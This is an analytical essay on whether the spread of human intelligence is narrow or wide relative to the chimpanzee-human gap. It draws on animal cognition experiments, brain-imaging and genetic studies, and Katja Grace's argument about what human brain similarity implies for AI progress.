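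If luck explained everything, nobody could predict who would succeed. Yet Daniel found that expected performance, meaning what someone could forecast in advance, is also very unequal in some fields, including scientific citations and awards. Past citations predict future ones, though the Matthew effect could produce this too. Scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, are better evidence because they come before a research career. They predict later citations and awards in mathematics, so some of the difference between mathematicians is there before academic rewards can have created it. (Contestants have often had years of coaching, so it need not be innate.)

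### Tasks that few people can do

Using feats such as general relativity as evidence for a wide range is circular, because they are famous for being at the limit of human ability. A defender of the wide view responded by replacing the famous problems with mathematical research in general. The defender suggested that people at the low end can't do any, and that a median person could contribute a little but would be much closer to the low end than to the best mathematicians. The critic who had raised the objection found this reasonable. It avoids choosing a problem by who managed to solve it, but the threshold still depends on how "research" is defined. If producing any new knowledge counts, almost anyone could do research, for example by counting the coins in a thousand strangers' wallets.

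The critic also asked how far the steep part of the curve extends. If a mind slightly better than the best human could find mathematics that no human would ever reach, the human range is a narrow band that happens to include the minimum ability needed for research. If it could not, humans already cover much of what is possible. We can't tell which is true from the output of human mathematicians, because it only shows the curve up to the best human.

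Ordinary jobs have the opposite bias, because employers design them for the workers they can find. If only one applicant in a thousand could do a job, employers would usually split it up, simplify it or leave it undone. A supermarket needs tills that nearly any cashier can operate, and a cashier ten times as quick would spend most of the day waiting for customers. The threefold range in simple jobs therefore depends partly on how employers arrange the work, just as the range in theoretical physics depends partly on which problems remain unsolved.

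## Whether the gap between humans and chimpanzees is larger than the gap among humans

Yudkowsky's diagram is accurate only if the gap between chimpanzees and the low end of the human range is many times as large as the gap between the low and high ends of that range. Testing this requires tasks that both chimpanzees and people can attempt, which rules out most school subjects and paid jobs.

### Learning to pick the odd one out

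In an oddity problem, the subject sees three objects, two of them identical, and gets a reward for choosing the third. In a harder version, dimension-abstracted oddity, the two matching objects only resemble each other, such as a small red cube and a small red ball beside a large blue cone. Careful experimenters use new objects on every trial, because an animal that keeps seeing the same three can learn which one hides the food.

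A participant in the LessWrong debate suggested comparing how quickly people and monkeys learn, to control for differences in training. The participant cited a 1960s experiment in which monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn a rule, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The figures probably come from a two-page paper by Strong, Drash and Hedges, published in 1968, on how species, experience and intelligence affect performance on dimension-abstracted oddity.

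The chimpanzees needed 550 more trials than the children, or 1.7 times as many. The children needed 622 more than the best humans, or 5.5 times as many. The gap among humans is larger by both measures, which doesn't fit the diagram.

However, the slow end of the human range is a group of young children, while the best humans were presumably adults. Older subjects generally learn these problems faster, so a low-scoring adult would probably need fewer than 760 trials. If such an adult hypothetically needed 300, the gap between chimpanzees and humans would be 1,010 trials and the human range only 162. As ratios, they would be 4.4 and 2.2. The published data don't include a group of slow adults, so we can't tell from them which gap is larger.

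Trial counts also vary widely between laboratories. *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in squirrel monkeys* (Thomas and Frost, 1983) cites a 1961 experiment in which chimpanzees and orangutans learned dimension-abstracted oddity in 530 to 640 trials, and monkeys in 940 to 2,060. Those apes needed fewer trials than the children in the later figures, most likely because the experimenters trained their subjects differently or set a different standard for having learned the rule.

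Noble and Thomas (1985), in *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in humans*, gave six versions of the problem to 60 university students, ten per version. A student passed after nine correct choices in ten successive trials. The median was about 9 trials on the easiest versions and 23.5 on the hardest. Thomas and Frost's four squirrel monkeys had taken 970 trials on average to learn the easiest version, about a hundred times as many as the students.

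Much of that hundredfold gap may come from the procedure. The monkeys had to make 36 correct choices in 40 trials, and nobody could tell them that one object in each set was the correct one. The students were told this before they began, and most had presumably done "odd one out" puzzles as children. A measure of how fast someone learns therefore still reflects what they learned earlier.

Eyesight may also affect the scores. In some problems, two objects were identical and the third differed from them in one feature. In others, the two matching objects differed in one feature and the third differed from both in two. The students did slightly better on the first kind, while the squirrel monkeys did better on the second. Noble and Thomas suspected this was because squirrel monkeys distinguish fewer colours than most people do.

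The students also differed from one another. On the hardest version, three of the ten had not passed after 65 trials. But 22 of the 60 students passed in nine trials, the minimum, so the experiment couldn't show whether some of those 22 were much quicker than others.

### Apes and two-year-olds

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) compared apes with preschool-age children. *The lemur baseline* lists the 16 tasks in their Primate Cognition Test Battery. Ten test understanding of the physical world, through tasks such as tracking a hidden object, comparing quantities or using a tool. The other six are social, such as following a pointing gesture or using a demonstrator's solution to a problem.

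The children were two and a half years old and the chimpanzees were ten on average. According to the summary in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, the two groups did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did much better on the social ones. Children succeeded in about three quarters of the social trials and apes in about a third.

Chimpanzees and toddlers score about the same on the physical tasks, and an adult would presumably pass nearly all of them. These results seem to count against the narrow view, but toddlers are well below the low end of the adult range, so most of the difference between toddlers and adults comes from growth rather than variation among adults.

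It is also unclear how well the battery distinguishes between species. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find their results largely comparable to those of apes. Ravens have also matched great apes on such tests. Either all these animals are about equally intelligent or the tasks miss much of what distinguishes them. In the second case, a tie between a chimpanzee and a toddler is weak evidence that they are close in intelligence.

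The social tasks have the opposite bias. A human gives the cues and demonstrations, so only the children are learning from their own species. Their lead could shrink if chimpanzees gave the cues.

### A chimpanzee that beat students at a memory test

A chimpanzee has done better than people in at least one task. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa flashed numerals on a touchscreen, then covered them with white squares, which the subject had to touch in the order of the numerals they hid. *A Circuit Model for Working Memory* describes a version with the numerals 1 to 9 in which a trained chimpanzee, Ayumu, did better than humans. When the numerals appeared for only about a fifth of a second, Ayumu kept his accuracy, while students' accuracy fell sharply.

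Ayumu had practised for much longer than the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave people extensive practice at the same task, and those people matched his accuracy. Inoue and Matsuzawa had also compared their best chimpanzee with ordinary students, which would overstate the ability of chimpanzees in general even if everyone had practised equally.

Chimpanzees' poor scores on tasks like this aren't due only to memory either. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, chimpanzees did worse as the number of numerals grew, even when the numerals stayed visible. Part of their difficulty was with the order of two-digit numbers, which people learn at school.

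On the numeral memory task, the chimpanzee scores within the human range, and a person who scores below him can match him with training. The results therefore don't support either side's picture of a long scale with the chimpanzee at the bottom.

### Brains across species

Brain measurements avoid the problem of finding a fair task, though they measure design distance rather than performance. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her collaborators count neurons by turning brain tissue into a liquid and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. Their approximate results include:

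| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.4 g | 71 million | 14 million |
| Rhesus monkey | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee (neurons estimated) | 390 g | 28 billion | 6 billion |
| Human | 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4,600 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

A human has about 58 billion more neurons than a chimpanzee, which is twice the difference between a chimpanzee and a mouse. As a ratio, however, the gap between humans and chimpanzees is much smaller, since a human has only three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee, and a chimpanzee has about 400 times as many as a mouse. The total is also a poor measure of intelligence. An elephant has more neurons than a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement.

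The encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body, has the same ambiguity. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* gives 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if measured as a difference (5 versus 2), but smaller if measured as a ratio (3 versus 5).

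These figures describe typical members of each species. For the range among people, the same essay cites a sample of 46 men with brain volumes from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, compared with 275 to 500 for chimpanzees. The smallest human brain in the sample was 550 cubic centimetres larger than the largest chimpanzee brain, a ratio of 2.1. The largest human brain was 450 cubic centimetres larger than the smallest, a ratio of 1.4. The gap between the species is larger by both measures, but not many times larger than the human range. A larger sample would contain more extreme human brains and shrink the gap.

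Scott Alexander drew a bolder conclusion from this in the essay. He imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the "village idiot" 50, an average person 100 and "Einstein" 200. Everyone on this scale is smarter than a chimpanzee, but the range among humans (150 points) is five times the gap between the chimpanzee and the village idiot (30 points). He compared this with the size of animals, where two kinds of blue whale differ more in absolute size than a bacterium and an elephant do.

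The whales show that such a scale is possible, but its scores are invented. Brain volume can't supply real ones either, because it doesn't measure how well a brain works and only weakly predicts intelligence among people. Alexander argued that it probably understates the human range, since most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient without making it smaller. It might also understate the gap between species, if human brains differ from chimpanzee brains in wiring as well as size.

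### Language, schooling and culture

Nearly every adult can hold a conversation, follow instructions about things out of sight and learn a recipe from a description, and no chimpanzee can do these things anywhere near as well. On a scale made up of such tasks, chimpanzees would be far to the left and almost all people would be close together, as Yudkowsky drew them.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly listed abilities that "Einstein" and the "village idiot" share. Both learned their native language without deliberate teaching, can guess what other people want and believe, and picked up the manners and religious taboos of their society. The commenter thought that people differ much more in slow, conscious reasoning, and guessed that someone who is good at it does more of it in half an hour than an average person does in a lifetime. This is surely an exaggeration, and the commenter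 offered only personal experience as evidence. But it is plausible that the abilities that separate people from apes are largely different from those that separate people from one another.

Schooling strongly affects the second group. A thousand years ago, most adults couldn't write or do written arithmetic. On a test of a hundred long divisions, a chimpanzee would score 0, a medieval farmer 0 and a modern accountant perhaps 98. Human scores would span almost the entire scale, with no gap between the chimpanzee and the lowest-scoring human. But if the farmer had grown up in a country with good schools, he might have scored close to the accountant.

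Tasks that children master by living among people who talk therefore support the narrow view, while tasks that take schooling or years of practice, such as algebra or chess, support the wide one. Thomas (1980), in *Evolution of Intelligence*, describes another difficulty with comparing animals. Primates seem better than other animals at transferring a rule between types of task, and at not applying it where it doesn't belong, but he saw no common dimension on which to compare such differences.

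Teaching also affects where chimpanzees fall on the scale. In relational matching, the subject sees a pair of objects and has to choose another pair with the same relation between them. If the first pair is two identical shoes, the right answer is two identical cups rather than a cup and a spoon. *Analogical reasoning and the differential outcome effect* (Flemming, Thompson and colleagues, 2011) reports that monkeys find this very hard to learn, unlike chimpanzees and humans. But some of the successful chimpanzees had already learned to use tokens as symbols, including Sarah, who had plastic tokens for "same" and "different". It isn't clear whether chimpanzees do better than monkeys because of their brains or because people taught them symbols.

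Herrmann and colleagues proposed that children have special skills for learning from other people, and argued that their results don't support the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence than apes. If they are right, a fairly modest advantage in social learning would give a child access to what thousands of earlier people worked out. An adult human could then perform far better than a chimpanzee even if the gap in what each could work out alone were much smaller.

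This supports the narrow view in one respect, because almost everyone is good enough at social learning to acquire a language and a trade. But it also means a person's place on the line depends on the society they grew up in. A child with Einstein's genes in a band of hunters 30,000 years ago would have had no algebra to do physics with, and might have looked little different from his neighbours.

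Researchers can't ethically raise people without language or culture to compare them with chimpanzees, but testing people with little schooling is a partial substitute. The magazine Nautilus describes a study that gave the same shape-matching test to monkeys, preschool children and adults of the Tsimané, an Indigenous people of the Amazon. The researchers found that monkeys and humans differed only in degree. This is evidence against an unbridgeable gap in geometry, but it doesn't show whether the difference between monkeys and humans is larger than the range among humans.

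### Where the human range begins

AI Impacts argues that human performance on most tasks extends to the bottom of the possible range. Some people in comas would fail at almost any cognitive task, and the group's impression is that there are people at every level between that and normal performance. Even at recognising a cat, some people can do only slightly better than if they were comatose.

If the human range includes everyone, even people in comas, then a healthy chimpanzee falls inside it, and there is no gap between chimpanzees and the least capable humans. But on this definition every species has a range that starts at zero, since a comatose chimpanzee or mouse would also fail at almost any task. The overlap therefore can't show that humans are unusually varied. AI Impacts seems to recognise this, since it says it is more interested in where normal human performance falls.

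"The least able human" therefore has no fixed place without a rule for choosing that person. Wechsler chose the person second from the bottom in every 1,000, who would have an IQ of about 57 on a bell curve. But three or four people in every 1,000 have an IQ below 50, several times as many as a bell curve predicts, because single mutations, chromosomal conditions and brain injuries add people at the bottom. Wechsler's person is therefore probably below 50, while "3 SD below average" means 55. Excluding people with a diagnosed condition would give a higher figure than either.

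A rough calculation shows how much the rule matters. On Wilson's scale of mental growth, a child of two and a half is at about 20.4 units, the average adult is at 31.1, and an adult 3 SD above average is at 34.1. Suppose that a chimpanzee is level with the child, as in the physical half of Herrmann's battery:

| Low end of the human range | Step from chimpanzee to low end | Low end to high end | First distance divided by second |
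|---|---|---|---|
| An adult who performs like an average four-year-old | 2.8 | 10.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 SD below the adult average | 7.7 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 SD below the adult average | 8.7 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| The average adult | 10.7 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The last row corresponds to the comparison between an average person and Einstein, which people sometimes use instead of the original one. This comparison makes the human range look narrow partly because it leaves out the half of humanity below the average.

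None of these ratios is large enough to make the low and high ends of the human range look almost identical compared with the chimpanzee. But Wilson's units change size with age, and matching a toddler at finding hidden objects doesn't show that a chimpanzee is as intelligent as a toddler overall. The chimpanzees were well behind the children on the social tasks, so using those tasks instead would increase the first distance in every row. Nobody knows by how much, because Wilson's scale has no entry for chimpanzees.

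## How much human brains differ from one another

The similarity of human brains is the best evidence for the narrow view. *My Childhood Role Model* lists three brain parts that "Einstein" and the "village idiot" both have, but chimpanzees have them too, so the list can't show that two people are closer to each other than to an ape. Showing that would require a reason why people couldn't have different mental machinery, and measurements of how much their brains vary.

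### Why people share complex machinery

The reason comes from evolutionary biology. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, gave a fuller version of Yudkowsky's argument about sexual reproduction sixteen years before his draft. They began by asking why anatomists find the same organs, connected in the same way, in almost everyone, even though each person has a unique combination of genes.

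Their explanation is that the parts of a complex organ depend on one another. Similarly, a car engine with a large change to one part won't run unless other parts change to match. An organ's design depends on hundreds or thousands of genes, and each child receives a random half of each parent's. If two people had differently designed organs, each built by its own large set of genes, their children would inherit only part of each set. A complex design can therefore last only if nearly everyone carries all the genes for it.

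Men and women both carry the genes for both reproductive systems, and a single gene on the Y chromosome determines which system develops. The two sexes are therefore not a real exception, even though their reproductive systems differ in many coordinated ways.

This leaves room for differences of degree. Stomachs vary in size, shape and acidity, and people might vary in how easily they become angry. A single gene can also spread on its own, as the gene for digesting milk in adulthood did. Tooby and Cosmides suggested imagining that everyone's brain started out identical and then received 10,000 microscopic lesions in random places, along with a few larger ones.

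The argument is persuasive about the kind of difference to expect between people, but it doesn't limit how much those differences affect performance. Even identical genes can produce animals as different as a worker ant and a queen, depending on diet. Tooby and Cosmides saw no evidence of comparable types among humans, apart from sex and age. The argument is also consistent with two species having different machinery, but it doesn't establish how much new machinery separates humans from chimpanzees.

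Tooby and Cosmides added that natural selection uses up genetic variation, so people should differ least genetically in the traits that matter most for reproduction. Intelligence doesn't fit this prediction well, because much of the variation in test scores is genetic. Either differences in intelligence mattered little to our ancestors' reproduction, or new mutations keep replacing the variation that selection removes.

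### Brain volume and test scores

Brain volume is the best-studied difference. Researchers usually report its relationship with intelligence as a correlation, which is 0 if a straight line relating volume to test scores doesn't help predict the scores and 1 if it predicts them perfectly. The square of a simple correlation is the share of the variance in scores that volume statistically explains.

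An early magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) study, published in 1991, found a correlation between brain size and intelligence of 0.51 among 20 men, which would explain about a quarter of the variance, and 0.33 among 20 women. Larger samples have mostly produced weaker correlations. A 2015 meta-analysis found an average of 0.24, or about 6 per cent of the variance. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average in that meta-analysis was 0.30 for published results and 0.17 for unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers were more likely to publish strong correlations.

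In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) updated the meta-analysis with data from more than 26,000 people and again found a correlation of 0.24. They also tried hundreds of defensible ways to select and combine the studies. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were no higher than 0.26. Another group had argued that the true correlation with the best intelligence tests is about 0.40, which would still leave 84 per cent of the variance unexplained.

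Nave and colleagues avoided the problem of unpublished results by registering their analysis in advance. In 13,608 adults from UK Biobank, a large British health study, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and test scores after adjusting for sex, age, height and ancestry. Volume explained 2.1 per cent of the variance in scores beyond what those factors did. This is less than the 3.6 per cent that squaring 0.19 would give, because volume overlaps with the other factors. The test had only 13 questions and a two-minute limit, and correcting for its unreliability raises the correlation to as much as 0.25, close to the estimates from the meta-analyses.

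None of these studies shows that a larger brain makes someone more intelligent. Better health or schooling could be linked to both, and mental activity might affect the brain.

### The expected difference between high and low scorers

We need to know how much brains vary in size to turn a correlation into cubic centimetres. *Sex Differences in the Adult Human Brain* (Ritchie, Cox and colleagues, 2018) reports brain volumes for 5,216 UK Biobank participants. The women's brains averaged 1,116 cm³, with a standard deviation (SD) of 90 cm³, and the men's averaged 1,234 cm³, with an SD of 98 cm³. In both sexes, the SD is about 8 per cent of the average. If volumes follow a bell curve, a brain 3 SD above average is 1.6 times as large as one 3 SD below, close to the ratio of 1.53 that Wechsler found for necks. *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence*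 gives similar SDs, between 80 and 98 cm³, for groups in India, Scotland and the wider UK.

Now compare women who score 2 SD above average on an intelligence test with women who score 2 SD below, or IQs of 130 and 70. Their scores are 4 SD apart. For each SD of score, the expected volume rises by the correlation multiplied by the SD of volume:

expected difference = 4 × 0.24 × 89.7 cm³ ≈ 86 cm³

For men, the same calculation gives 94 cm³. Both differences are just under 8 per cent of the average brain. With the most extreme correlations from Pietschnig and colleagues, the difference for women would be 36 or 133 cm³.

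The high-scoring women's brains would therefore be about 1.08 times as large as the low-scoring women's, whereas a human brain is roughly three times as large as a chimpanzee's. If we picked one woman from each group at random, the lower-scoring woman would still have the larger brain about a quarter of the time.

Brain volume explains little of the 60-point IQ gap between the two groups. Nave and colleagues estimate that an extra 100 cm³ goes with a score only 0.14 SD higher, so the 86 cm³ difference goes with about 2 IQ points. The 86 cm³ figure assumes that the relationship between volume and IQ is a straight line. Nave and colleagues found signs that it weakens or disappears at the extremes, in which case the real difference in volume may be smaller.

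The average difference in brain volume between men and women is another reason not to treat volume as a measure of intelligence. Men's brains are 118 cm³ larger on average, which is more than the expected difference between the high and low scorers of either sex. Yet men scored only 0.18 SD higher on the short reasoning test that Ritchie and colleagues used, and studies with broader tests find little or no difference in average intelligence. Other features may compensate for size. Women had a significantly thicker cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, in 47 of the 68 regions that Ritchie and colleagues measured.

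### Cortex and white matter

Measurements of particular parts of the brain don't predict intelligence much better. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used four tests to estimate the g factor and had scans and at least one test score for 18,426 people. Grey matter contains most of the brain's cell bodies, and white matter is largely the fibres that connect them.

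| Measure | Correlation with g | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Total brain volume | 0.28 | 8% |
| Grey matter volume | 0.28 | 8% |
| Volume of healthy-looking white matter | 0.25 | 6% |
| Volume of single regions of the cortex | 0.06 to 0.22 | 0.4% to 5% |
| Volume of single structures below the cortex | 0.06 to 0.26 | 0.4% to 7% |
| White matter microstructure, two overall measures | 0.09 and −0.07 | less than 1% each |
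| Volume of white matter damage | −0.11 | 1% |

The two measures of microstructure describe how water moves through the tissue, an indirect sign of how the fibres are arranged. The regional results are for volume, but surface area and thickness don't seem to be much more informative. Ritchie and colleagues found that all three correlated below 0.20 with both of their tests in every region of the cortex.

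These percentages can't be added together, because people with large brains tend to have large regions too. Cox and colleagues' overall measures of grey and white matter together explained about 6 per cent of the variance in g, which is slightly odd because the table implies that grey matter alone explains 8 per cent. The figures come from separate statistical models, so they aren't exactly comparable, but both are below 10 per cent.

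The combined measures explained 5.4 per cent of the variance among participants aged up to about 63 and 13.6 per cent among older ones. An earlier study of people aged about 73 had found as much as 21 per cent. Part of the relationship in old age may come from differences in how much brains have deteriorated, which are weak evidence of how people's brains differed when they were young.

No single region accounts for the differences in intelligence. Every region of the cortex correlated positively with g, and the correlations were highest in parts of the frontal lobe and in the insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain. We would expect roughly this pattern if people differ by many small adjustments, but not if high scorers had an extra component.

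However, the method couldn't have found an extra component, because software fitted each scan to a standard map with 48 regions of the cortex on each side. The map does work for thousands of people, which is evidence of a common layout.

### Genetic differences

Two people differ at roughly one DNA letter in a thousand, while a person and a chimpanzee differ at a little over one in a hundred. This supports Yudkowsky's ordering, but counting letters is a crude measure of design, because most differences have little or no effect and one change to an important gene can matter more than thousands of changes elsewhere.

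Heritability is the share of the variation in a population that goes with genetic differences within it. Nave and colleagues cite a heritability of about 0.8 for both brain anatomy and cognitive performance. They also cite a genetic correlation of about 0.3 between the two, which means that the genetic influences on them overlap, but only partly. If these estimates are right, the overlap alone would produce a correlation between brain anatomy and test scores of

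√0.8 × √0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

This matches the meta-analyses of brain volume, although the agreement is partly luck because the estimates come from different studies. It also means most of the genetic influence on intelligence is unrelated to genetic influence on brain anatomy, at least as these studies measured it.

Finding the genes involved has been harder. In a genome-wide study, researchers compare hundreds of thousands of common variants across a large sample, then add up their tiny estimated effects to give each person a polygenic score. In 2018, James Lee and colleagues studied the education of 1.1 million people and combined the results with data on cognitive traits. The resulting scores explained 7 to 10 per cent of the variance in cognitive performance, a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.32, which is similar to the one for brain volume.

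Some of this prediction comes from family background. Parents pass on genes and also provide a home, so a child with a high polygenic score may also have had more books. Comparing siblings helps, because they grow up in the same family and chance determines which of their parents' variants each one inherits. Saskia Selzam and colleagues compared fraternal twins in 2019 and found that polygenic scores predicted cognitive traits about 60 per cent more strongly between families than within them. At that rate, a correlation of 0.30 between families would be about 0.19 within them, and the share of variance explained would fall from 9 per cent to under 4 per cent.

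The many tiny genetic effects fit the account by Tooby and Cosmides, in which people differ by small adjustments to shared machinery. But polygenic scores explain far less of the variation in intelligence than the 80% implied by a heritability of 0.8. Some of the gap may come from rare variants, or from common ones whose effects are too small to estimate accurately. The older heritability estimates may also be too high.

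### Differences too fine for a scan

Weak correlations between brain measurements and intelligence are not evidence that brains are nearly identical. If brain volume explains 6 per cent of the variance in test scores, the other 94 per cent could come partly from large brain differences that scans don't measure, and partly from upbringing, health and error in the tests.

Brain scans leave a lot unmeasured. The sharpest images in the study by Cox and colleagues had a resolution of one millimetre. A brain has 86 billion neurons in about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so one cubic millimetre contains about 70,000 neurons on average, along with their connections. The white matter scans were coarser, with each point covering eight cubic millimetres. Two brains could therefore have the same volume in every region and still differ in billions of connections.

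Such differences can greatly affect what someone can do. Learning Finnish, for example, must change something in a person's brain, but the brain's total volume stays much the same. Some evidence also links fine structure to test scores. Cox and colleagues mention earlier research in which people with sparser and better-organised dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive signals, tended to score higher than their grey matter volume would predict.

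The argument from sexual reproduction gives some reason to expect that the unseen inherited differences are also matters of degree, since a wholly different circuit would need many genes to be inherited together. But a small change in chemistry can still have a large effect. In phenylketonuria, which Tooby and Cosmides list among the major disruptions, variants of a single gene leave a child with too little of one enzyme. The amino acid phenylalanine then builds up in the blood and, without treatment, usually causes severe intellectual disability. A child with the same variants who starts a special diet soon after birth usually has an IQ in the normal range.

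## Whether similar brains mean a small engineering step

Even if the least and the most able people have nearly identical brains, getting from one level to the other is easy only for someone who starts with such a brain. For example, a special diet can allow a child with phenylketonuria to develop a normal IQ because the child already has a human brain and the diet prevents damage to it. The same diet would not give a chimpanzee a normal human IQ. An engineer whose machine performs at the low end of the human range may have built something very unlike a human brain, so reaching the high end may not be easy.

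Katja Grace made this objection in 2015, in AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine*. She argued that the most able people need not have better-designed brains, because they could have better instances of the same design.

### Rocket cars and dead brains

In her analogy, someone owns a yard full of rocket cars that all look alike, though some reach a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. The owner is also building a car, which is still slower than all of them. Because the rocket cars are so similar, the owner expects the home-made car to be going very fast soon after it reaches two miles an hour.

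Two slow cars can need very different amounts of work to become fast. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains almost all the design work of a working one, so fixing it might take an afternoon. Grace roughly estimates that getting from the first car that could exceed two miles an hour to a rocket car takes about two centuries.

Her most extreme comparison is with a dead brain. Machines outperformed dead people long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that they would soon outperform living people.

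A dead brain does differ from a living one in everything that matters, since nothing in it is running. But this objection also weakens the original argument, because Yudkowsky's evidence that "Einstein" and the "village idiot" are close was that they have the same brain parts, and a corpse has those parts too.

The analogy works best for a machine that functions as intended but has a weak design. AI developers also build faulty versions of good designs, and a programmer who fixes one bug may see a large improvement the same afternoon. Anyone who could copy a living brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, would find Einstein's about as easy to copy as anyone else's. In both cases, a small difference between human brains would mean a small engineering step. Whether the inference holds therefore depends on why a machine is at the low end, which we can't learn from human anatomy.

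### How harmful mutations persist

Grace also argues that people would differ in intelligence no matter how hard intelligence was to design. This argument relies on mutation-selection balance, a standard idea in population genetics.

Each person inherits about 70 new mutations, according to *The evolution of personality disorders*, and these are far more likely to be neutral or harmful than helpful. People who carry a harmful one have slightly fewer children on average, so natural selection slowly removes it. *Population genetics* (2024) explains that harmful variants persist at a low frequency, where new mutations add them as fast as selection removes them.

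For a single position in the DNA, let q be the share of all copies that have the harmful version, and μ the chance that a normal copy mutates in one generation. Let s be the proportion of offspring that a person with two harmful copies loses, and h the fraction of that loss that falls on a person with one. The balance then works as follows:

1. Mutation raises q by about μ per generation, because nearly all copies are still normal and can mutate.
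2. Selection lowers q by about hs × q per generation, because nearly every carrier has only one harmful copy.
3. The frequency stops changing when these amounts are equal, which gives

q = μ / (hs)

*An estimate of the average number of recessive lethal mutations* (2014) uses this equation with a mutation rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. If one harmful copy reduces its carrier's expected number of children by 0.1 per cent, then hs is 0.001 and q is 0.000012. Everyone has two copies of the position, so about one person in 42,000 carries the variant.

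One such variant hardly matters to the population, but there could be a great many. Suppose that the genome has 10 million positions like this, out of about 3 billion, and that each harmful copy lowers IQ by one point. The average person then carries 2 × 10,000,000 × 0.000012 = 240 of them. Some people inherit more and some fewer, with a standard deviation of about √240, or 15.5. Harmful mutations alone would then give IQ a standard deviation of about 15 points. (The 10 million positions and the one-point cost are invented to reproduce the real spread. They show that the mechanism could be strong enough, not that it is.)

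The calculation uses the mutation rate, the number of positions, and how much each variant harms reproduction and IQ. It has no term for how hard the brain was to design. If evolution had taken ten times as long to produce the same brain, people would still differ by the same amount.

This limits how much we can learn from noticeable differences in ability between similar brains. Suppose we would be certain to see such differences if intelligence were easy to improve, and 80 per cent likely to see them if it were hard, because mutations would usually produce them anyway. Someone who was 50 per cent confident that it was easy should then become only 56 per cent confident. Grace wrote that the strength of the inference depends on how likely harmful mutations are to produce significant variation on their own, and she thought this probability shouldn't be very low.

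She allowed one exception, which is that the harm done by a typical mutation might be closely related to how hard it is to design a slightly better brain. If single random changes often shift ability by a lot, small deliberate changes might too. Difficulty could also be related to the number of positions where mutations can occur, since a more complicated brain may need more genes. In that case, a wide range would be weak evidence that intelligence was hard to design.

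### Rare and common variants

The equation predicts that more harmful variants should be rarer, which geneticists can test. *The deleterious mutation load is insensitive to recent population history* (2013) gives the resulting loss of average fitness as 2μ for each position, however harmful the variant is, because a variant that does ten times the damage is a tenth as common.

An early study, *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants*, counted each person's rare variants in protein-coding DNA and found no link between this load and intelligence test scores in childhood or old age. But the study had only two groups of participants, and its method missed many rare variants.

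*The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) used far more data, the protein-coding DNA of 454,787 UK Biobank participants, and did find a link. People with a larger number of rare variants that cut a protein short tended to have less schooling, slower reactions and lower reasoning scores. About one participant in 1,900 has such a variant in the gene KDM5B, and these carriers scored 0.55 SD lower on the reasoning test, equivalent to about 8 IQ points.

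That is a large effect for the carriers and a tiny one for the population. The share of the variance that it explains is roughly

(1 / 1,900) × 0.55² ≈ 0.00016

or 0.016 per cent. If half of all copies of some other gene had a harmful version, that version would explain as much by lowering scores by only a quarter of an IQ point per copy. In an analysis of education by Chen and colleagues, a score built from common variants explained 1.3 per cent of the variance, while two classes of damaging rare variants explained 0.15 and 0.05 per cent.

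These percentages understate the contribution of both kinds of variant, because the common-variant score was imprecise and the rare variants came only from protein-coding DNA, a small part of the genome. Hill, Arslan and colleagues (2018) captured more of the genetic contribution in *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects*, a study of about 20,000 people in Scotland, most of whom had relatives in the sample. Relatives share long stretches of DNA, including variants that standard genotyping misses. Common variants explained 23 per cent of the variance in general intelligence, and the additional variants that relatives share explained another 31 per cent. These additional variants include rare ones and stretches of DNA that some people have lost or duplicated. Hill and colleagues considered this result consistent with mutation-selection balance.

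Rare variants have a smaller role in estimates from whole-genome data. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 347,630 people of European ancestry and defined rare variants as those with a frequency below 1 per cent. Across 34 traits, rare variants accounted for an average of 20 per cent of the heritability estimated from relatives, and common variants for 68 per cent. The rare variants' share was largest for education, at about 43 per cent of what the measured variants explained. Hill and colleagues' figures imply 64 per cent for education, but their second group includes more than rare variants.

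For UK Biobank's short reasoning test, which it calls fluid intelligence, all the measured genetic variants together explained 33 per cent of the variance, compared with 41 per cent in the estimate from relatives. Both figures are below the 60 to 80 per cent that twin studies and similar designs suggest for general intelligence. The test's unreliability may explain much of the gap. Van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*, report that people's scores on two occasions correlate at only about 0.6. Dividing 41 per cent by 0.6 to correct roughly for this gives 68 per cent.

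But some of the apparent genetic effect may be geographical. Wainschtein and colleagues found that their estimates for education and fluid intelligence were too high until they adjusted for where in the United Kingdom people were born.

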